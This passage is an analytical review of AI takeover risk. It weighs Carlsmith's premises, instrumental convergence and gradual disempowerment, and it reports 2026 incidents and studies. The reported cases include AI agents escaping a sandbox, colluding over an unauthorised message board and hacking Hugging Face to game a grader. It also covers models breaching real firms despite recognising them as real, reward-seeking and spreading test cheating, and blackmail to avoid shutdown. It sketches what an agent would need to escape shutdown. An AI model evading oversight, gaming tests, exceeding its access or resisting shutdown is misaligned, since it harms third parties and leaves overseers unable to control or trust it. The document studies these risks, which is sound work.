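Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but didn't publish new numbers for each premise. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40%.

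Some readers thought 5% was too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that it meant being 95% sure of avoiding such a disaster. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem biases people towards low answers, because it treats safety as the default rather than something people have to achieve. Carlsmith checked for this kind of bias by rewriting the argument with three premises, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. He admits this was a weak check, because he already had the longer version in mind.

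### Whether anyone will build such systems

The best reason to expect superintelligence is that engineers can build machines without the limits of the human brain. The main objection is that current methods might never produce it. In an interview summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argues that today's AI is not technically on course for general intelligence. Even if he is right, the possibility premise holds if AI surpasses humans at just some of the tasks that bring power. By late 2026, models were carrying out long plans and outperforming experts at several such tasks, so this objection is now much weaker.

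Carlsmith himself doubted the incentive to build AI systems that plan, because people might do the same work with collections of specialised tools that don't. Companies have instead built general agents as fast as they can. According to Chan and colleagues, staff at leading AI developers now hand core research tasks to teams of these agents.

If the first two premises are certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, the product is 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%. The other numbers may need to change too. When Carlsmith judged how hard alignment would be, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on it. Developers who already have such systems, or nearly have them, won't have that long before the problem matters.

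### Whether most goals give a reason to seek power

Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for almost any goal. A system that wants to calculate digits of pi, cure a disease or make paperclips can do more of it with money and computers, and none if someone switches it off. It would therefore have a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown whatever its final goal, even if it didn't hate people.

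Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in 2021. In a simple example, an agent will end up permanently in one of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If the rewards for the ten states are shuffled at random, each state is equally likely to be the best, so being switched off is best only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards, the best policy tends to keep more options open.

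Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this proves much less than it seems to. If engineers in the same example replaced the "off" state with 90 harmless states that the agent could never leave, such as counting sheep in 90 different ways, the best of the resulting 99 states would be a harmless one 91% of the time. The same reasoning would then imply that most agents would choose to count sheep. If a clever agent might instead treat all 90 states as much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do, and the conclusion about shutdown fails too.

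Thorstad's broader objection is that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an agent that seeks power may seek only a little. The argument that AI would take over requires systems that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that resist being switched off.

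Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be random, then works out which choices they would favour. He finds three slight biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping the same desires, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be delayed by stopping to acquire a data centre. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis that artificial agents would seek power, but does not address whether they would take it from others.

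These criticisms succeed against the claim that almost any intelligent machine would try to take over, but they are less effective against a claim about the machines people actually make, whose goals are not random. Developers train agents to finish long, difficult tasks, and money, access and people's cooperation are often useful for those tasks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that training may therefore reward seeking power, and that punishing a system when it is caught doing so could teach it to hide the behavior.

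Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that people wrongly assume intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he attributed that wish to evolution, which shaped humans as social animals competing for survival. On this view, machines would have it only if people built it in. He is probably right that a machine would not want status for its own sake, but the argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on such a drive. A company can take over a market simply because its managers want more sales.

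Events in 2026 have weakened LeCun's objection more than Thorstad's. Agents with no built-in urge to rule have gained access that nobody gave them while pursuing ordinary assigned tasks. None is known to have tried to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's question about how far they would go remains open.

### Whether training controls what a system wants

Under Carlsmith's alignment premise, a system is safe enough if it never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. Developers might achieve this by shaping the system's goals, limiting its abilities or controlling where it runs.

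Training can go wrong in two ways even when developers mean well. First, they may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a case in which researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, they may reward the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to seek the keys themselves and ignored chests when it found plenty of keys.

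Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think such failures would be fatal in a superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow modern AI rather than designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, but no one chooses or can fully inspect the resulting goals. Evolution similarly "trained" humans to have children, but humans became clever enough to invent contraception. A superintelligence would have far more new options than humans did, so its behaviour could drift much further from what its makers intended.

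They also think people would get only one chance, because methods that work on a system too weak to escape may fail on the first one that can, and nobody could repair that failure afterwards. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that they see loss of control as the default outcome.

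The comparison with evolution is suggestive but has an obvious weakness. As Carlsmith noted in 2021, people can steer how they train AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. Developers can also examine a model for unwanted desires and try to retrain it, and evolution had no equivalent process. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers little evidence for its conclusion. They are hardly neutral, since by their own account critics say their company's work will destroy the world. But the complaint has some merit, because an analogy can show how training might fail without showing that it almost certainly will.

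Thorstad adds that language models understand human values much better than older systems did. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, for sensible moral reasons. This makes crude misunderstandings less likely. But a model's answer in a short conversation is weak evidence of what a later model would do over months of work, and a system can understand what people want without acting on it.

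The more optimistic view of alignment is that developers can move from today's models to superintelligence in small steps, fixing what goes wrong in each slightly stronger system and using the trustworthy ones to help check the next generation. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes the danger seriously but rejects Yudkowsky's view that catastrophe is more than 98% likely.

Step-by-step correction has worked so far in the limited sense that people can still correct the models. It depends on testers noticing failures, and Chan and colleagues say recent generations have become harder to oversee. It also depends on having enough time between generations. If progress became ten times as fast, developers who now have a year to study a problem would have about five weeks. The near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares is not justified, but neither is confidence that today's methods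 will work on much stronger models.

### Whether people would react in time

Even if alignment is hard, people might refuse to use dangerous systems. Companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina did. Carlsmith also expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. He gave a 35% chance that the power-seeking premise is false, mostly for these reasons.

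Carlsmith still thought the premise more likely true than not, because warnings don't guarantee a solution. A developer who punishes a system for lying may only teach it to tell lies that nobody catches. More capable systems may also be better at predicting what testers look for, so visible failures could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained. And once a few reckless companies profit from using a risky system, cautious ones come under pressure to follow. He compared this with climate change, which scientists and governments understood decades before they did much about it.

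Warnings of this kind came in 2026. Developers responded with pauses and stricter controls but kept building more capable systems. This suggests that people react to such warnings, though it doesn't show that they would give up a profitable system they could not make safe.

### Whether intelligence is enough to win

A system that seeks power may not be able to get it. To argue that a superintelligent system could, supporters of the takeover argument often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, not stronger. Carlsmith calls this comparison "far from airtight", noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

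The argument is stronger when it considers the number of AI systems as well as their intelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Copies of an AI system might share information and coordinate far better than people. They could hack, earn money, persuade people to help and take over automated factories or weapons. They would not need a single leader to take control, because humans could lose power to many competing systems, as chimpanzees lost it to many competing human groups.

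Narayanan and Kapoor reject the inference that a highly capable AI would therefore be powerful. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world, which depends on the access, money and authority that people give it. A brilliant adviser with no vote, budget or keys is capable but not powerful. They argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For the same reason, they don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence.

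They also expect adoption to be slow. Companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the cost. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They think people can control AI by limiting what it may do, without first aligning it, and this doesn't seem particularly hard to them.

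Slow adoption protects air traffic control better than it protects an AI company. AI developers adopt their own systems almost immediately, as Anthropic's figures show, and those systems are close to the computers and model weights that a takeover would need. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing internally hacked into another company, Hugging Face, without permission, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* adds that profits and the rivalry between the United States and China will push people to remove the barriers to adoption.

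Recent evidence also casts some doubt on their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations, in which AI beat champion debaters and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction. After coaching, the best humans could also match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. But a real AI system would not have those limits, and persuasion is one way it could turn capability into power.

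LeCun expects good AI to defend against bad AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to analyse podcast interviews, summarises his argument that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages much as spam filters block spam, and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. This is a good reply to the fear of a single machine outsmarting everyone, but a weaker one if most advanced systems share the same flaw, because the defenders' assistants will have it too.

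Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. If people couldn't recover, they would have to contain every serious attempt by an AI to take control. If each attempt independently had a 99% chance of being contained, the chance of containing 100 in a row would be about 37%. People would presumably improve their defences after each attempt, but later attempts could also come from stronger systems.

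The capabilities of 2026 models therefore don't refute the distinction between capability and power. Intelligence alone still doesn't remove many of the barriers to taking control, and Carlsmith already allowed for these in his 40% estimate for disempowerment. But it is now less certain that people will be slow to remove those barriers.

### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith was most confident of his last premise, to which he gave a probability of 95%. He doubts that very intelligent machines would discover what is truly good and act on it. If someone programs a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win. Thorstad mentions a different objection, that the machines that replaced humans might be wiser and more numerous. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may be right, but thinks people should choose it knowingly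 rather than have it forced on them by systems they had lost control of. Better models do little to settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

### The premise that matters most

Carlsmith's argument fails if any of its premises is false, but much more danger would remain in some cases than in others. If the possibility premise were false, the danger might still arrive after 2070. If the disempowerment premise were false, people would still face repeated attempts to take power, and their defences would have to keep working as AI improved. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know that those defences would keep working, and they say their framework may need revising once AI is far more advanced than today.

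The argument would be weakened most if its alignment premise were false. If safe systems were about as easy to build as dangerous ones, even careless companies would have little reason to use the dangerous kind. Greater capability would also improve safety, because the strongest systems would help people stop the few that misbehaved. A takeover would then probably require someone to build a power-seeking system, either on purpose or through an unusually bad mistake, and that system would face many others that were at least as capable and under human control.

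## What the behaviour of present systems shows about control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was, and some called it implausible, according to a summary by the security association ASIS International.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It covers the most capable models those companies were using internally at the time. METR judged that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. It expected agents to become able to make such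 deployments substantially more robust within months.

Both findings mainly concern what AI systems could do. Control also depends on whether systems tend to use their abilities against people's wishes, and much of the later evidence from 2026 is about that tendency.

### Three explanations for the same break-in

Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program, and it steals an administrator's password while doing so. It may be following its task too literally, because nobody told it not to take passwords. It may be seeking reward, if training has taught it to do whatever earns a high score from the grader, the automated process that marks its work. Or it may be seeking power for its own ends, and want the password for something unrelated to the repair.

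These explanations predict different behaviour after the theft. A clear instruction should stop an agent that is just too literal. An agent that seeks reward would ignore the instruction if it expected a higher score for doing so, but would have no use for the password once its score was safe. An agent with goals of its own would try to keep the password and would have good reason to hide it from people. The theft alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because access is useful in every case, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

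### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do.

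OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but the agents exploited flaws in a shared internal service to get online and leave one another messages. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some agents then looked for answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

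The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. The Decoder reports that they carried out about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It also reports stolen credentials on four other platforms. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

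On July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public, OpenAI connected it to its own models. In late May, one of its teams had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company failed to act on.

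METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined why the agents did it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had a method of producing the hidden text for any task. But they wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

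Reward-seeking explains this better than excessive literalness does. An overly literal agent would have submitted the text it already had, or kept trying to break into the practice program. Many agents also recognised that they were probably going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because of the goal. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer.

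There is also some evidence of power-seeking. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, though the group was still mainly trying to pass the test. Greenblatt found that agents aimed their deception mostly at the automated scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the most severe exceptions, an agent attached a misleading description to malicious code.

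The agents also disagreed with one another, which would be surprising if they had shared a hidden plan. Some called the attack unethical and refused to take part. One stopped because it recognised that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

The investigation covered only one week, although the unauthorised messages had begun in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The investigators also could not run new tests on the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They could therefore describe what the agents did and wrote, but could not find out how the model would have behaved if, for example, someone had told it that its score was already safe.

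OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and named four contributing patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents' adoption of one another's goals. It found that the instructions and software around its public products could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. It said its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved that monitoring knowing what to look for, so the monitoring might work less well against a new kind of attack. Even so, much of the failure came from leaving protections switched off.

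### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had asked each model to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network, and had told it that everything was a simulation with no internet access. But the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

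| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data at a company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised the system as real in all four runs, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation |
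| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The most convincing explanation is that the models followed their instructions too literally. They had orders to attack, nobody had told them which systems were off limits, and the information they did have was false.

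That reading fits Opus 4.7 less well. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but it carried on in all four. To publish its software, Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number and then the money to pay for one, before finding a way that needed neither. Anthropic says this fell short of the behaviour it wants, whatever the model believed. The model was seeking resources, but only to finish the task it had been given.

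The newest model behaved best. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

### Learning to please the grader

A model that seeks reward is hard to detect because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then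 faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that favoured finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that favoured honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two conditions had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

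The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version. When documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, training made comparatively little difference. This suggests that the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

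Training a model to cheat increased the grader's influence on its choices. On one set of short tasks, the average influence on a coding choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, and from 2 to 15 points in a similar version of Kimi K2.5.

These results are good evidence of reward-seeking in the models tested. They don't rule out power-seeking, because a model could seek its grader's approval as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such a model from one that seeks approval for its own sake. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple.

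The 9% figure means that the late version usually kept its promise when it expected a reward for honesty. But if its honesty depends on what it expects the grader to reward, its behaviour in a test is a poor guide to what it will do when it thinks nobody is grading.

### Cheating that spreads

The agents in the Hugging Face incident picked up methods and goals from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of influence, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test, and an honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

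When working alone, 7% of AI agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Agents seem to have taken both permission and a method from the record. Among agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included a sentence promising that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. This supports the idea that agents took acceptance as permission, though the excessively literal reading remains possible because the sentence was in tension with the rule. Permission doesn't easily explain why agents copied cheats marked as rejected in the record, but those agents had at least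 learned how to pass the test.

Most of these results are consistent with reward-seeking, since the agents broke an explicit rule to pass. The experiments provide no evidence of power-seeking, because cheating gave the agents no lasting access or resources.

The spread of cheating had limits. The researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Honest warnings greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 2 did so after two warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

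This kind of influence matters for control because developers hope to have AI systems check one another. If three checkers each failed independently 7% of the time, all three would fail in about one case in 2,900. If the second and third could see an earlier failure and copied it 94% of the time, all three would fail in about 6% of cases. Vaid's reviewer was reliable, which suggests that checkers can do much better than this, at least when they are judging the work rather than trying to pass the test themselves.

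### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Of the behaviour described here, this looks most like a system seeking power for its own ends.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, offer a less sinister explanation. They think gaps in safety training left the model to treat the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behave as it expected an AI in that story would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because a capable system acting out a takeover story could do as much damage as one that wanted power.

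The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away in older Claude models. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Using examples that also included good reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%.

Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced the rate to roughly zero. It needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the most effective training on examples like the test. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader, separate assessment, which suggests that the model had learned more than to pass one test. In another experiment, the researchers reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% using stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

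Other attempts have worked less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about aligned rather than misaligned AI made no substantial difference in the more realistic tests. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

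The two Anthropic findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over, while Lindsey argues that much of it does not. Anthropic says its improved training has made its models substantially better aligned since Claude Opus 4.5, but the later Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Researchers also can't tell from a lower rate of misbehaviour in a test whether a model has better values or has learned more about what graders approve of.

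### Pauses, safety cases and outside evaluators

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the pause would last two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested new safeguards. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

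These changes did not end the problem. A research model later gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. GPT-6 Astra also went beyond its assigned task in AISI's simulations. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The halt system would help only after someone had noticed a problem, and in July the agents were back online for 11 days before OpenAI's security alert led to an investigation.

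OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In a safety case, a company has to explain why it thinks a model is safe, so that others can look for mistakes in the argument. But a case that relies on good behaviour in tests is only as strong as the evidence that the model would behave the same way outside them.

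Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of its own incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt to training and organisational changes among the consequences.

Both companies have since given outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

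Embedded evaluators could notice warnings that a company's own staff overlook, as OpenAI's staff did in May. But they depend on companies' cooperation. METR acknowledges that any company could have quietly withdrawn from its February and March study. It also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not especially relevant to its main assessment. Legislation could make some protections compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July, would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems.

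### Whether agents could take over the internet

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned about AI agents taking over the internet. The Hugging Face incident makes the early stages of such a takeover easier to believe. Agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems, shared what they learned and used computers without authorization. No leader directed them from the start, and they were pursuing only a test score.

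To take over the internet, though, agents would have to keep running after their developer tried to stop them. The agents in July depended on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could end their runs once it understood what was happening. To keep running elsewhere, they would have needed a copy of the model's weights, enough specialised chips to run it, because most hacked computers could not run a leading model, and a way to replace machines as people disconnected them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents tried to set up an independent copy, and Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself to outside computers in any of its incidents.

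The February finding that systems could not cause a full loss of control is therefore a weaker guide to later models, although nothing in July refuted it. Agents built on an open-weight model would not need to steal the weights, and no developer could shut down every copy. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach capabilities comparable to those of its July agents soon.

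## How humans could lose agency without a takeover

Even if every AI system did what its owner asked, people could lose control by handing over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. This differs from a takeover, in which AI systems would act against people's wishes.

### What agency means for a person and for a society

Human agency is people's ability, individually and together, to make and reverse the decisions that shape their lives. A person has it if they can choose a job or a doctor and later switch. A society has it if its members can change course together, for instance by voting out a government or repealing a law. Having one kind of agency doesn't guarantee having the other. People under a mild dictatorship may run their private lives as they like but have no say over war or taxes.

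Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They acknowledge that this number doesn't measure how influence is shared, so it could be high even if a few people make all the decisions. By their definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People in that position might still be numerous and prosperous.

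Using AI, relying on it and being unable to take a decision back from it differ in how hard it is to stop. A person who merely uses AI can stop without losing much. A person who relies on it can also stop, but will do worse until they relearn a skill or find someone who has it. Someone who can't take a decision back either couldn't bear the consequences of stopping or no longer has the power to stop.

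### A pilot, a government and a benevolent ruler

The ability to take back control from an automated system is of little use to people who lack the skill to do its job. An airline pilot on autopilot has agreed to the route and can switch the system off with a button. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots mishandled the aircraft, and it stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Society still kept its agency, because investigators could find out what had gone wrong and regulators could change how pilots train.

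A government might be unable to collect taxes or pay pensions without AI. That dependence alone wouldn't put AI in charge, since governments depend just as heavily on electricity, but AI can also influence what a government decides. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, imagines elections continuing while representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend.

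One test of whether voters still have agency is whether the AI carries out the opposite programme after they elect a party that proposes it. They can have agency even if nobody can switch the AI off, but they have probably lost it if policy stays the same whoever wins. Dependence on the AI makes this loss more likely. A government that would need five years to train human replacements can't credibly threaten to stop using the AI, which gives the AI's supplier a great deal of bargaining power.

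The hardest case is a system that nobody can ever overrule, but that makes every important decision well and leaves people healthy, safe and free in their private lives.

Some people would still call this a catastrophe. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, people ruled by a kind machine have lost their freedom, however well they live. A more practical argument, which doesn't require agency to be valuable in itself, is that the system might have the wrong idea of a good life. If people in 1700 had built a machine to enforce their moral views forever, it might still be protecting slavery.

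Others would say that what matters is how well people's lives go. Most people in history have had little influence over their rulers, and human rule has brought many wars and famines. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, takes a similar view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent compared with what AI could be, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that was truly on humanity's side.

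These views conflict less over handing decisions to AI than over doing so permanently. People who could take the decisions back, but never wanted to, would be in much the same position as the pilot. Making the arrangement permanent helps only if people would otherwise undo it by mistake. Defending permanence takes a great deal of trust in the machine, because it means deciding in advance to prefer its judgement to that of every later generation, including generations that know things its builders did not.

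### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people everywhere could lose their influence without any AI system planning to take it. According to the paper, states, businesses and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and perhaps even more because these institutions have always needed people.

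In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses therefore need people as workers and customers. States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave even selfish rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear along with them.

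AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people would have much less work to move on to. A government could tax AI companies instead of workers, and its security forces could use machines that never refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple economic model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people's position was secure.

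Competition puts pressure on companies and countries to delegate decisions to AI. A company whose staff check every decision may lose customers to a faster rival. A country that insists on human officials and officers may fall behind one that doesn't, and if each country fears this, all of them may delegate more than they would like. Students and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, and people without those skills are easier to replace.

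Finally, losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. Even attempts to help can make people more vulnerable. If a state supports citizens who can't earn wages, they depend on its payments, while it no longer depends on their taxes.

People could become richer throughout this process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people direct 99% of the economy and AI systems direct the other 1%. If the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 30%, the two parts are about equal after 20 years. After 40 years, people have more than three times as much to spend as they did at the start, but they direct less than 1% of the economy.

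Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards its own goals. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### Whether people would keep control anyway

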